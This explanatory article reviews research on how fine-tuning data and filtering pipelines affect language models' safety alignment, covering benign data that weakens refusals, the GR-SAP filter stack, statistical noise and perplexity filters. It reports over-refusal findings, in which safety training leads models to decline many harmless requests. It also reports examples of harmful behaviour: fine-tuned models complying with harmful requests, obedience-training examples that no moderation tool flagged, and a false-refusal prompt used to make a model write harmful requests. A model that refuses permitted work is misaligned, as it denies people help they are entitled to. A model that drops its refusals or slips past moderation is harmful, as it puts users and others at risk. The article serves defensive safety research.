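# Data filtering pipelines for fine-tuning language models and their effect on safety

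## Why fine-tuning data affects safety, and where filters act

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained language model on a smaller dataset, usually prompts paired with the responses a developer wants. It can turn a general chat model into a maths tutor or a medical assistant. Developers filter the data just before fine-tuning by removing or rewriting some of the examples. Many filters target low-quality text, such as garbled or repeated passages. These filters can also affect safety, because fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety alignment, the training that makes it decline harmful requests.

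A fine-tuning set consists of *m* prompts *x* with responses *y*. Training adjusts the model's weights θ, the numbers that determine its output, to minimise the loss

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

The fine-tuning loss is small when the model gives a high probability to the responses in the fine-tuning set, and it contains no term for safety. Refusals and the new skill depend on the same network, so an update that makes those responses more likely can also change how the model responds to a request that isn't in the data.

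### Harmless data can weaken refusals

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known early demonstration. The researchers trained two chat models for one pass over Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions with answers, then gave each model 330 harmful instructions from 11 categories. GPT-4 scored every response from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate was the share of responses that scored 5. This rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat. Training on Dolly, a similar collection, had a somewhat smaller effect on both models.

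Openly harmful data did far more damage, with 100 harmful examples raising GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate to 91.8%. But Qi and colleagues also wrote ten examples with no toxic wording that trained the model to present itself as an absolutely obedient agent. Ten epochs of fine-tuning on these examples raised the rate from 0% to 87.3%, and none of the moderation tools the researchers tried flagged any of them. A filter that screens only for harmful content would have let through both these examples and Alpaca.

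Those models are several generations old, but the effect persists in newer ones. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models, using five harmless datasets. In 84 of these versions, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. For example, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refuses a test prompt asking for instructions on robbing a bank, but after training on 1,600 Alpaca examples, it starts to plan the robbery. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) also reports a substantial rise in harmfulness after training on Dolly, in models of up to 32 billion parameters.

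How much fine-tuning weakens refusals depends a good deal on the kind of data. In the experiments of Cao and colleagues, Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 models trained on it with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights frozen. Data with a narrow task and a fixed kind of answer, such as the school maths problems of GSM8K, mostly left refusals intact, though GSM8K raised compliance by 23 to 35 points in one model, OLMo-2-13B. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs*, found that the layout of the answers alone can affect safety. Training on a medical dataset raised Llama-3's rate of unsafe responses to plain harmful questions from 4.4% to 15.3%. When they reformatted the same answers as itemised Markdown, the rate after training was 4.5%.

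Not every study finds lasting damage. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained four models on tasks with checkable answers. Safety generally fell during the first two passes over the data, then improved, and both 8-billion-parameter models ended about as safe as they started. But in *GR-SAP*, Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on GSM8K, and its harmful-response rate on one test set, WildJailbreak, rose from 10.5% to 22.9%. WildJailbreak includes requests disguised to get past refusals, which may explain why the damage appeared there but not on the plainer requests that Cao and colleagues used to test a closely related model.

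A fine-tuned model may comply with harmful requests because it no longer distinguishes them from harmless ones, or it may still distinguish them but refuse less often. Cao and colleagues tested this by fitting a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, on each original model and applying it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the end of the request, the probe separated harmful from harmless requests as well as before, even in a model that complied with 91.7% of the harmful ones. Just before the answer began, however, the activations for harmful requests had shifted towards the harmless side, and the shift was larger in models whose refusals had weakened more. This correlation does not show that the shift causes the compliance. *DataShield* (2026), which proposes a filter for harmless instruction data, also attributes the loss of safety to a stronger tendency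 to comply.

The loss of safety seems to come more from the content of the responses than from training itself. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, kept the Alpaca and Dolly questions but trained a small Llama model on its own answers to them. The model stayed much less harmful than it did after training on the original answers. This is encouraging for filtering because it means the choice of examples can affect safety.

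### Task data and safety data

Filters can act on task data or safety data. Task data teach the model the new skill. Safety data pair harmful requests with safe responses, and developers mix them in to preserve safety alignment. The mixing ratio is the share of safety data in the whole set. At a ratio of 0.1, a set of 7,168 examples holds about 717 safety examples.

A developer's task data might contain 10,000 everyday instructions, including a request for five job-interview tips answered with a cheerful list. Nothing in that example is harmful. A filter like *DataShield* looks for safety-degrading examples, which weaken a model's refusals whether or not they look harmful, and it would drop the interview tips if it predicted they would have that effect.

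Fang and colleagues create safety data by having the model write requests on 38 sensitive subjects and then answer them. A guardrail model, which classifies prompts or responses as safe or unsafe, screens the answers. The developer can then drop a flagged pair or keep the request and replace the answer with a refusal. Requests that the model answers unsafely before fine-tuning are called hard examples. One such request asked for a vivid murder scene to help with a crime novel, and Llama-3 agreed to write it.

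A result for one kind of data may not hold for the other. Dropping the interview tips loses a little task data but may remove a push towards compliance. If the murder scene is dropped, the unsafe answer goes, but so does a request on which the model still needs training. Adding safety data can even make a model less safe. When Fang and colleagues mixed in examples from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, after discarding those labelled unsafe, Llama-3's average harmful-response rate was 31.6%, compared with 6.3% with no safety data.

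Adding more safety examples does not make up for poor quality. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca with 250, 500 and 1,000 safety examples added, and measured harmfulness rates of 21.8%, 19.7% and 22.1%. All three are lower than the 31.8% measured without added safety examples, but far above the original model's 5.5%.

### The pipeline and its tools

A full pipeline runs in this order:

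1. **Perplexity:** drop texts that a language model finds extremely predictable or extremely unpredictable, since they are often trivial or garbled.
2. **Near-duplicates:** where several examples have almost the same wording or meaning, keep one.
3. **Domain restriction:** keep only examples close enough to the chosen subjects.
4. **Exclusion or revision:** drop the examples that a guardrail model flags, or replace their unsafe content with a safe version.

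Fang and colleagues apply the whole sequence to safety data. Their first three steps check only the requests, and the guardrail model then checks the responses.

Steps 2 and 3 need a measure of closeness in meaning. An embedding model supplies it by turning each text into a vector, a list of numbers, such that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. Zhou, He and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of LLM × DATA*, give the example of two advertisements for sports shoes that share hardly any phrasing. Comparing strings of characters would miss the resemblance, while comparing embeddings can catch it. The usual comparison is cosine similarity:

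$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For the vectors (1, 2) and (2, 1), the dot product is 4 and the product of their lengths is 5, so the similarity is 0.8. A filter with a duplicate threshold of 0.85, which Fang and colleagues use, would keep two texts with these embeddings. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, but the arithmetic is the same.

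Other filters compare examples by their effect on the model. The gradient of the loss on a single example lists, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight increased slightly. Training moves the weights a small step η against the gradient. One step on example *z* therefore changes the loss on another example *z′* by roughly

$$\Delta L(z') \approx -\eta \, \nabla L(z') \cdot \nabla L(z)$$

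If the two gradients point in similar directions, training on *z* also teaches *z′*. A harmless example can therefore make a harmful answer more likely, and some methods for finding safety-degrading examples rely on this effect.

The quality of step 4 depends on guardrail models, which make mistakes. Their accuracy is usually measured by the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged responses that are unsafe with the share of unsafe responses that the model catches; 100 is perfect. In *RealGuard* (2026), the widely used WildGuard averages 77.9 on judging responses and Llama Guard 3 averages 65.1. WildGuard's scores vary widely between test sets, with 94.7 on one and 64.1 on SafeRLHF. Newer guardrail models are only modestly better. On the six test sets in *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), Qwen3Guard averages 83.6 and WildGuard averages 81.4.

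### Measuring the result

The harmful-response rate is the percentage of test requests that get a response judged unsafe. For a set *Q* of harmful requests, a model *M* and a judge *J* that outputs 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe, Li and colleagues write it as

$$\text{rate} = \frac{100}{|Q|} \sum_{q \in Q} J(q, M(q))$$

Researchers also call this measure the harmful score or attack success rate, and it depends on the judge as well as the model. On the same four test sets, Fang and colleagues measured an average of 37.3% for the original Mistral model with WildGuard as judge and 23.6% with Llama Guard 3. They chose WildGuard, which also flags the unsafe answers in their safety data, so any type of unsafe answer it misses affects both the training set and the score.

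A low rate of unsafe responses is not enough on its own, because a developer could achieve it by skipping fine-tuning or by filtering out so much task data that the model learns little. Measuring task accuracy would expose this failure to learn, but not every problem. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained models on multiple-choice and yes/no questions until they also answered safety prompts with single letters or words. Llama Guard 3 judged many of these meaningless replies unsafe, although task accuracy was high. It is therefore sensible to read a sample of the responses as well.

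The rate can also fall because the model refuses too much. Over-refusal means declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), Lu, Xu and colleagues give the example of asking how to kill a Python process. They mixed 1,000 refusals of toxic prompts into 20,000 Alpaca examples. Two of their three models then refused more than 90% of toxic prompts, but refusals of similar harmless prompts rose above 20%. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the two kinds of prompt having similar gradients, so that training on one also affects how the model responds to the other. Conversely, *Safety for Whom?* (2026) reports that longer training could reduce over-refusal while raising compliance with harmful requests.

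This matters particularly for revision. In Fang and colleagues' safety data, refusing to write a murder scene for a novelist counts as a success, though many readers would consider the request legitimate. Their evaluation measures task accuracy and harmful responses, but not over-refusal.

Finally, chance has a large effect. Each training run starts from a random seed, which affects details such as the order of the examples. Fraser and colleagues trained models five times on identical data with different seeds, and in the most extreme case the share of harmful requests fulfilled ranged from 73% to 82%. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, runs that differed only in their seed had a median difference of 5 points and a maximum of 26. Sampling adds noise even when the weights stay fixed. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that when the sampling seed and temperature (the setting for randomness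 in the output) varied, responses to 18–28% of harmful prompts, depending on the model, changed between refusal, partial compliance and full compliance.

If a filter lowers the harmful-response rate by two points in a single run, the whole drop could be due to chance. Several runs per condition help, provided researchers report the spread as well as the average. When Fang and colleagues trained Llama-3 on GSM8K three times without safety data, the harmful-response rate averaged 9.2% with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. When they mixed in Aegis, a public safety dataset, the average fell to 6.9%, but the standard deviation rose to 4.6 points, twice the apparent improvement.

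## A filter stack measured one step at a time

Fang and colleagues measured what each filtering step adds by filtering one body of safety data in stages and fine-tuning models on the output of each stage. Their method, GR-SAP, filters only the safety data. The model generates this data itself because developers seldom publish the examples they used for safety alignment.

### How the experiment works

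A model with good safety alignment rarely writes harmful requests when asked directly, so the researchers falsely tell it that it has refused a request over concerns about, for example, theft. They ask it to repeat the request and explain the refusal, and they write the opening words of its reply, leaving the model to fill in the request. Doing this 512 times for each of 38 subjects, from terrorism to copyright, produces 19,456 requests per model. The researchers then send each request to the model as a new message and pair it with the model's answer.

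The filters have these settings:

1. A small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, computes the perplexity of every request. The 5% with the lowest scores and the 5% with the highest drop out, about 1,946 requests in all.
2. If two requests have a cosine similarity above 0.85, only one stays.
3. A request drops out if its similarity to the keyword for its subject, such as "cybercrime", is below 0.5.
4. WildGuard checks each answer together with its request, and the flagged pairs then go through exclusion or revision. For revision, the researchers send the request to the model again with a note that it is harmful and an instruction to refuse.

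The first three steps are cumulative. Exclusion and revision are alternatives, and both start from the set that has passed all three. Generating and filtering the data for one model takes about 13 minutes on a single H100 graphics processor.

Fang and colleagues support the approach with a short theorem. Suppose a request *x* has probability $p(x)$ in the original safety data and $q(x)$ in the generated data, and an answer *y* to that request has probability $p(y \mid x)$ in the original data and $q(y \mid x)$ in the generated data. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far one distribution is from another and equals zero when they match. The divergence between the two datasets splits into two parts:

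$$\text{divergence} = \sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)} + \sum_x p(x)\sum_y p(y \mid x)\log\frac{p(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)}$$

The first part depends only on the requests, which the first three filters act on. The second depends on the answers, and it grows when the model complies with a request that the original data would have paired with a refusal. The theorem doesn't show how much either part affects the harmful-response rate, so the experiment has to measure that.

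The researchers fine-tuned on five tasks. GSM8K and MATH contain maths problems, and MedQA contains medical exam questions. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible ending to a sentence, and in WinoGrande it picks which of two options fills a blank. The training sets have 7,168 to 10,240 examples, of which 717 to 1,024 are safety examples (a mixing ratio of 0.1). The researchers ran the step-by-step test on Llama 3 and OLMo 2. With six versions of the safety data, five tasks and three runs per condition, each model required 90 fine-tuning runs.

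The harmful requests come from four test sets, WildJailbreak, BeaverTails, SafeRLHF and WildGuard, the last of which shares its name with the guardrail model. The main result is the average rate of harmful responses over these sets and all five tasks. WildJailbreak contributes most to this average. Before fine-tuning, Llama 3 responded harmfully to 10.5% of WildJailbreak requests but to no more than 2.5% on any other set. The choice of test set can also reverse a conclusion. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on GSM8K, it became safer than the original on one set and less safe on another.

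### Harmful responses after each step

| Safety data in the mix | Llama 3, harmful-response rate (%) | OLMo 2, harmful-response rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.28 | 0.95 |
| Raw | 5.91 | 0.55 |
| + perplexity filter | 5.72 | 0.54 |
| + near-duplicate removal | 6.24 | 0.55 |
| + domain restriction | 5.99 | 0.57 |
| + exclusion | 4.99 | 0.55 |
| + revision (instead of exclusion) | 0.58 | 0.50 |

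Before fine-tuning, Llama 3's average was 3.73%. Training without safety data raised it to 6.28%, and adding the raw safety data barely lowered it. The three filters on requests hardly changed the rate. Exclusion lowered it by a percentage point, but only revision made Llama 3 safer than it was before fine-tuning.

OLMo 2 behaved differently. Its rate before fine-tuning was 0.60%, and the raw safety data alone brought it back to about that level. No filter then changed it by more than 0.07 percentage points. Fang and colleagues conclude that filtering brings little benefit to models that are already very safe. This makes sense because a model that seldom answers unsafely gives the last step few unsafe answers to remove or rewrite.

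### Which changes exceed the noise

Fang and colleagues list the standard deviation of the three runs for each task, followed by an average. For Llama 3 with raw safety data, the five deviations are 0.27, 1.06, 0.75, 0.79 and 0.47. Their ordinary mean is 0.67, but the table gives 0.72, which matches the root mean square:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.27^2 + 1.06^2 + 0.75^2 + 0.79^2 + 0.47^2}{5}} = 0.72$$

This number describes the typical spread of single runs on one task. The overall average combines 15 runs, so it should vary much less, because some of the chance errors cancel. If the errors on the five tasks are independent, the standard error (the expected size of the chance error in the average) is

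$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{5}\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{5}\frac{s_t^2}{3}} = \frac{\text{root mean square}}{\sqrt{15}}$$

where $s_t$ is the standard deviation for task *t*. For the raw data this gives 0.72 / 3.87 = 0.19 points. The standard error of a change between two conditions is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. Near-duplicate removal, for example, raised the rate by 0.52 points, and the two standard errors of 0.21 and 0.23 combine to 0.31. The increase is therefore 1.7 standard errors. A change of less than about two could easily be due to chance.

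| Change to Llama 3's safety data | Effect on rate (points) | Standard error | Effect ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding raw safety data | −0.37 | 0.20 | 1.8 |
| Perplexity filter | −0.19 | 0.28 | 0.7 |
| Near-duplicate removal | +0.52 | 0.31 | 1.7 |
| Domain restriction | −0.25 | 0.33 | 0.8 |
| Exclusion | −1.00 | 0.32 | 3.1 |
| Revision compared with exclusion | −4.41 | 0.23 | 19 |

Fang and colleagues call the ups and downs during the first three steps "safety drift" and argue that this drift makes the final step necessary. The simpler reading is that the first three filters had no measurable effect on safety. The reason to include the final step is the large result it produced.

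The request filters could still have a real effect that the experiment was too noisy to detect. Together, the three filters changed the rate by +0.08 points, with a 95% interval from about −0.5 to +0.7. An 80% chance of detecting a 0.25-point effect would have required about 40 runs per task in each condition. The design may also have weakened the filters' effect, because fine-tuning used at most about a thousand safety examples from a pool that began with more than 19,000. Near-duplicates that are common in the pool can be rare in a sample of that size.

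Three runs are also too few to estimate a standard deviation well. The true value could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the estimate. After domain restriction, the listed deviation is 1.86 points for GSM8K and 0.05 for HellaSwag, but the real difference is probably smaller.

These estimates also assume that errors are independent across tasks, which may not hold because all five tasks draw on the same generated safety data. An unusually good or bad set could shift them all in the same direction. If the errors were perfectly correlated, the effect of exclusion would shrink from 3.1 to 1.7 standard errors, while the advantage of revision over exclusion would still be about nine standard errors. The individual tasks give exclusion some support, since all five had lower rates with it than with raw data, although the difference on MATH was only 0.07 points.

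For OLMo 2, revision beats exclusion by 2.7 standard errors. The difference may be real, but it is only 0.05 percentage points, or one harmful response in 2,000.

Repeated runs show only the variation caused by what researchers change between them. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained Llama 3 on three tasks in succession without safety data. With the task order fixed, the final harmful-response rate had a standard deviation of 2.5 points across three seeds. Changing the order moved that rate between 19.6% and 52.1%.

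Fang and colleagues also generated every test response at temperature 0, which removes sampling noise but differs from many real deployments. Fraser and colleagues found that fine-tuned versions of a small Llama model were more harmful on average at a temperature of 0.7 than at 0, while Mistral showed no clear difference.

### Task accuracy

Filtering the safety data hardly affected what the models learned from the task data. Averaged over the five tasks, Llama 3's accuracy stayed between 64.6% and 64.8% across all six versions of the safety data, and OLMo 2's stayed between 59.4% and 59.6%. The largest gap between revision and exclusion was on GSM8K, where Llama 3 scored 65.3% with revision and 67.2% with exclusion. That gap is 2.6 standard errors, but one gap of this size is unsurprising among so many comparisons.

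Fang and colleagues also ran a broader comparison, adding Qwen2.5 and Mistral, of the revised safety data against no safety data. Accuracy fell by less than a point in most cases, but Mistral's accuracy on WinoGrande dropped from 82.35% to 73.09%, and the standard deviation between runs rose from 0.94 to 8.49 points.

The drop is 1.9 standard errors, and with only three runs the true effect could be anything from a very large loss to a gain. The spread is the more useful finding, because a developer who fine-tunes Mistral once could get a much worse model than the average suggests. The problem isn't limited to generated safety data, since the deviation was 16.95 points with BeaverTails in the mix, though only 0.48 with Aegis. WinoGrande requires a bare "A" or "B", so Mistral may have stopped following the answer format rather than lost the skill. Reading its wrong answers would show which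 of these happened.

Answer format could also distort the safety scores. HellaSwag, WinoGrande and MedQA all train the model to reply with a single letter. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that such replies can be misjudged, and the effect can be large. After training on another multiple-choice task, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's measured harmful-response rate rose from 6.8% to 35.8%.

Safety data contain answers in full sentences, so mixing them in might prevent this failure and make fine-tuning look safer than it is. The comparison between revision and exclusion is less vulnerable to this problem because both conditions include safety data. The same large difference appears on the maths tasks, which require written solutions. The rate was 4.53% with exclusion and 0.44% with revision on GSM8K, and 5.09% and 0.34% on MATH.

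### What the revision result may reflect

Revision replaces unsafe answers with refusals and also keeps the hard examples that exclusion drops. These can make up as much as half of the safety data, or about 358 of the 717 examples in the smallest training sets. The gap of 4.41 points therefore combines the effect of better answers with the effect of harder requests, which may teach the model more. A third condition could have separated the two effects by adding the same number of refusals for requests that the model already handled safely.

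Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiments come close to that condition. For every 5,000 task examples, they mixed in 500 safety examples, including 350 harmful requests paired with refusals. They kept only harmful requests that the original model already refused, so none of the 350 was a hard example. After training on the three tasks, Llama 3 responded harmfully to 1.2% of requests from HarmBench, a set of direct harmful requests, compared with 38.3% when trained without safety data and 5.8% before fine-tuning. A model can evidently reach a very low rate without hard examples, at least on direct requests. WildJailbreak's disguised requests may be more demanding.

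This result suggests another reason why exclusion helped Llama 3 so little. In Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's data, every harmful request is paired with a refusal. But the pairs that remain after exclusion need only have answers that WildGuard labels safe, and some of these may be cautious replies that still comply with the request.

*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) tests the effect of request difficulty more directly, by comparing models trained on the hardest half of a set of harmful prompts with models trained on a random selection. On WildJailbreak, an 8-billion-parameter model had a harmful-response rate of 2.1% after training on the hard prompts and 3.1% after the random ones. For a 3-billion-parameter model, the rates were 1.1% and 0.9%. Hard prompts had a clearer advantage when the training data also included an equal number of harmless prompts written to look like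 attacks. The rates were then 5.1% with hard prompts and 7.9% with random ones for the larger model, and 3.4% and 6.8% for the smaller. All these differences are smaller than the gap between revision and exclusion, so hard examples probably explain only part of that gap, although the experiments differ too much for a strict comparison.

WildGuard's double role as filter and judge is unlikely to explain the success of revision, since most judges would recognise a plain refusal as safe. It is more likely to explain the effect of exclusion, which removes exactly the kinds of answer that WildGuard penalises. That effect is also small. For the original Llama 3, switching the judge from WildGuard to Llama Guard 3 lowers the average rate from 3.73% to 2.70%, about as much as exclusion did. The difference between judges would cancel out if it were the same in every condition, and scoring the existing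 responses again with a second judge would show whether it is.

The most serious gap in the experiment is the missing measure of over-refusal. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tracked it and found that it rose sharply as harmful responses fell:

| Model and safety data | Harmful responses, HarmBench (%) | Harmless requests refused, XSTest (%) | Harmless requests refused, OR-Bench-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
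| Mistral, original | 52.1 | 4.8 | 13.0 |
| Mistral, fine-tuned without safety data | 69.6 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| Mistral, fine-tuned with safety data | 1.0 | 28.0 | 66.4 |
| Llama 3, original | 5.8 | 4.8 | 72.4 |
| Llama 3, fine-tuned without safety data | 38.3 | 3.5 | 11.1 |
| Llama 3, fine-tuned with safety data | 1.2 | 24.9 | 77.2 |

Mistral's refusal rate on OR-Bench-Hard rose from about one in eight requests to two in three. Task scores did not reflect this change. Mistral's code completion score, for example, stayed between 53.2 and 54.1 with or without safety data in the mix. Refusals rose even though 150 of the 500 safety examples were harmless requests with helpful answers. GR-SAP has no step that adds such examples.

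In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, the 8-billion-parameter model trained only on harmful prompts refused 74–84% of harmless prompts that looked like attacks and 32–36% of plain harmless ones. Adding harmless prompts to the training data reduced these rates to 30–51% and 14–17%. The reduction was smaller after training on hard prompts than on random ones, so other methods that increase the share of hard examples may also make these refusals harder to reduce.

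Llama 3's rate of 0.58% after revision may therefore come with a substantial rise in over-refusal, though the size of the rise depends on the method. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) fine-tuned the older Llama 2 on GSM8K, with harmful examples making up 10% of the data. One defence replayed safety examples and trained the model to reproduce its original output scores on them. It held the harmful-response rate to 2.3%, but the model refused 14.4% of harmless requests. Another defence penalised departures from the original model's outputs, without using safety examples during fine-tuning. The harmful-response rate was 2.7% and the model refused only 3.0% of harmless requests, but the protection collapsed when the share of harmful examples doubled.

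### More safety data and the rebound at 0.3

Fang and colleagues also varied the mixing ratio between 0 and 0.3, using the revised safety data. A ratio of 0.1 worked well for both models. OLMo 2's harmful-response rate on WildJailbreak fell from 2.94% to 1.67% after GSM8K training and from 3.02% to 1.38% after MATH training. But as the ratio approached 0.3, the rate rose again in most cases. Llama 3's rate on WildJailbreak rose from 0.86% to 8.07% with GSM8K and from 0.62% to 4.54% with MATH. The larger amount of safety data helped much less than the smaller one, though even 8.07% is well below the 22.9% measured without safety data.

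The paper suggests, but does not test, that too much added data causes "distributional drift", in which noise from the generated examples makes the model worse at distinguishing what to refuse. This explanation is somewhat surprising, since refusals in the training data would normally make a model refuse more.

Other experiments have not found such a strong rebound. *Unforgotten Safety* compared 50, 150 and 250 safety examples alongside 5,000 GSM8K examples, some of them harmful. With the replay defence, the harmful-response rates were 3.5%, 2.4% and 2.3%. The benefit therefore levels off early, but the highest ratio tested was only about 0.05, so these results can't rule out a reversal at higher ratios. *DataRx* (2026) varied the ratio on GSM8K for Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, and found that safer models generally refused more harmless requests. The results also differed markedly between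 safety datasets, so one ratio is unlikely to suit them all.

The rebound could instead come from a limited supply of hard examples. Suppose Llama 3 gave 400 unsafe answers while generating its safety data. After revision, these could make up half of the 717 safety examples at a ratio of 0.1, but less than a fifth of the 2,150 at a ratio of 0.3. Most of the added examples would be requests that the model already answered safely, sometimes by complying. Raising the ratio while keeping the share of hard examples constant would test this. If harmful responses still increased, the amount of safety data would be the more likely cause.

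## Perplexity thresholds

The perplexity filter in Fang and colleagues' pipeline scored only the requests in the safety data, and its effect on Llama 3's harmful-response rate was too small to distinguish from chance. Other filters score responses or whole documents and use different cut-offs. Most of the evidence for them is about data quality or the model's skills, with very little about safety.

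### Calculating perplexity

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. For a text of *N* tokens with probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots, p_N$, Yu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *SynthCoder*, define perplexity as

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{\log p_1 + \log p_2 + \dots + \log p_N}{N}\right)$$

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.1, 0.8, 0.25 and 0.5 to the words of the response "Add the eggs slowly". Their negative logarithms are 2.30, 0.22, 1.39 and 0.69, which average 1.15, so the perplexity is $e^{1.15}$, or about 3.2. This corresponds, on average, to choosing among about three equally likely words each time. If the first probability were 0.9 instead of 0.1, the perplexity would fall to 1.8.

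The average inside the exponential is the fine-tuning loss per token, so a low-perplexity response is one the model was already likely to give. A single token's perplexity is one divided by its probability. "Add" has a perplexity of 10, and "the" has a perplexity of 1.25.

### Which text, and which model

In fine-tuning data, a filter can score the prompt or the response. To score a response *y* given its prompt *x*, the model reads both, but the average covers only the response. The probability of each response token then depends on the prompt as well as on the earlier tokens of the response:

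$$p_t = P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

A response's perplexity can depend heavily on whether it is scored together with its prompt. "Canberra" is surprising on its own but predictable as the answer to a question about Australia's capital. A filter that scores only prompts cannot distinguish a refusal from a set of harmful instructions in the answer. Filters for pre-training data, the large body of text from which a model first learns language, usually score whole documents.

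Perplexity also depends on the scoring model, so a numerical cut-off chosen for one model may be far too strict or too loose for another. A small outside model takes little compute and measures how unusual a text is in general. For *PRIMUS*, a collection of cybersecurity training data, Yu, Chiang and colleagues (2025) used a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from the four before it, and trained it on Wikipedia. Scoring with the model being fine-tuned instead measures how unusual the text is for that model. *SynthCoder* takes this approach and builds a separate training set for each of its two models, because they can give the same example different scores.

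### Cut-off rules

The simplest rule is to remove every text whose perplexity is above a single upper limit. *PRIMUS* applies this rule to each source separately, with a limit chosen by manual inspection. Separate limits make sense because a scorer trained on Wikipedia will give a vulnerability report a higher perplexity than an encyclopaedia article, even if both are well written.

*SynthCoder*, which trains models to fill gaps in computer code, removes the 5% of examples with the lowest perplexity and the 5% with the highest. Its rationale is that the model can already write the lowest-scoring code, and that the highest-scoring examples include more errors. A percentage cut-off like this removes a tenth of the data regardless of quality, whereas a fixed perplexity limit removes more from a bad set than from a good one.

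In chat data, the high-perplexity tail might contain garbled text and wrong answers, but also rare names and specialist vocabulary. The low-perplexity tail might contain boilerplate and repeated phrases. It might also contain refusals, since "I can't help with that" is highly predictable when a safety-aligned model scores it after a harmful request. Filtering out low-perplexity responses could therefore remove good safety data.

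Neither rule reliably catches harmful text, because perplexity measures how predictable a text is, not what it could be used for. Clear instructions for stealing a car may be as fluent as clear instructions for repairing one. Scoring responses with a safety-aligned model doesn't solve this. Such a model gives a low probability to an opening that agrees to a harmful request, but the rest of the answer is often easy to predict once it has started. If the first five tokens of a 200-token answer each have a probability of 0.001 and the other 195 each have a probability of 0.6, the perplexity is 1.96. It would be 1.67 if all 200 tokens had a probability of 0.6, so few cut-offs would separate the two answers.

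Perplexity can help find harmful text if the scoring model is trained on such text. *Perplexed by Quality* (2022) proposed training a model only on adult and harmful documents, then keeping web pages whose perplexity is above a threshold, because low perplexity from this model means that a page resembles the unwanted material. Brandizzi, Abdelwahab and colleagues (2024), in *Data Processing for the OpenGPT-X Model Family*, applied this reverse rule to pre-training data for European languages. They trained their scorer on adult websites and removed every document with a perplexity below 5.

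This filter targets only text that resembles adult websites, so a textbook-style explanation of how to make a weapon could easily pass. The OpenGPT-X paper covers only data preparation and doesn't measure whether the filter made the resulting models safer.

### Evidence on quality

An earlier study of pre-training gives some of the clearest measurements of what perplexity filtering does for task performance. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained models from scratch on two collections of web text, the fairly clean C4 and the noisier OSCAR. Their filter kept the quarter of documents with the lowest perplexity, as scored by a 5-gram model trained on Wikipedia. They then averaged rescaled scores on 19 language tasks:

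| Training text | Model size (parameters) | Score, unfiltered (± standard error) | Score, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 2.8 billion | 20.9 ± 0.4 | 21.0 |
| C4 | 4.2 billion | 22.2 ± 1.4 | 25.3 |
| OSCAR | 2.8 billion | 19.4 ± 0.5 | 20.1 |
| OSCAR | 4.2 billion | 21.4 ± 0.5 | 23.3 |

Muennighoff and colleagues recommend reserving filters for noisy data. The results for the smaller models fit this advice, although the gain on OSCAR, the noisier collection, is only slightly larger than the standard error. The results for the larger models fit it less well because filtering raised the score by 3.1 points on C4 and 1.9 on OSCAR. The unfiltered scores are averages of five models, but the filtered scores have no measure of spread, so it's hard to tell which collection benefited more.

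The same experiments compared one-sided and two-sided cut-offs. With the larger model on C4, keeping the most predictable half of the documents gave a score of 24.7. Keeping the middle half, which removes a quarter from each end, gave 24.0. Both sets contained 89 billion tokens, so the amount of data does not explain the difference. Removing highly predictable documents had no visible benefit here, but the result may not carry over to fine-tuning, where the model has already learned much more.

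*PRIMUS* reports a 15.88% improvement in its combined cybersecurity score after further pre-training. That improvement reflects the whole data collection, including other filters and the removal of near-duplicates, so it doesn't show how much perplexity filtering contributed. The score also doesn't measure whether a model refuses harmful requests.

### Why predictable responses might preserve safety

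Perplexity could affect safety indirectly. If the model already assigns high probability to the responses in the task data, training may change it less and leave more of its refusals intact.

The mathematics supports the first part of this argument. A model computes a raw score *s* for every possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities. If the token in the training data has probability *p*, the slope of the loss with respect to that token's score is

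$$\frac{\partial(-\log p)}{\partial s} = -(1 - p)$$

In the earlier example, the size of the slope is 0.9 for "Add" and 0.2 for "the". Unlikely tokens produce larger updates to the model, but only experiments can show whether these updates damage refusals.

### Low-perplexity token learning

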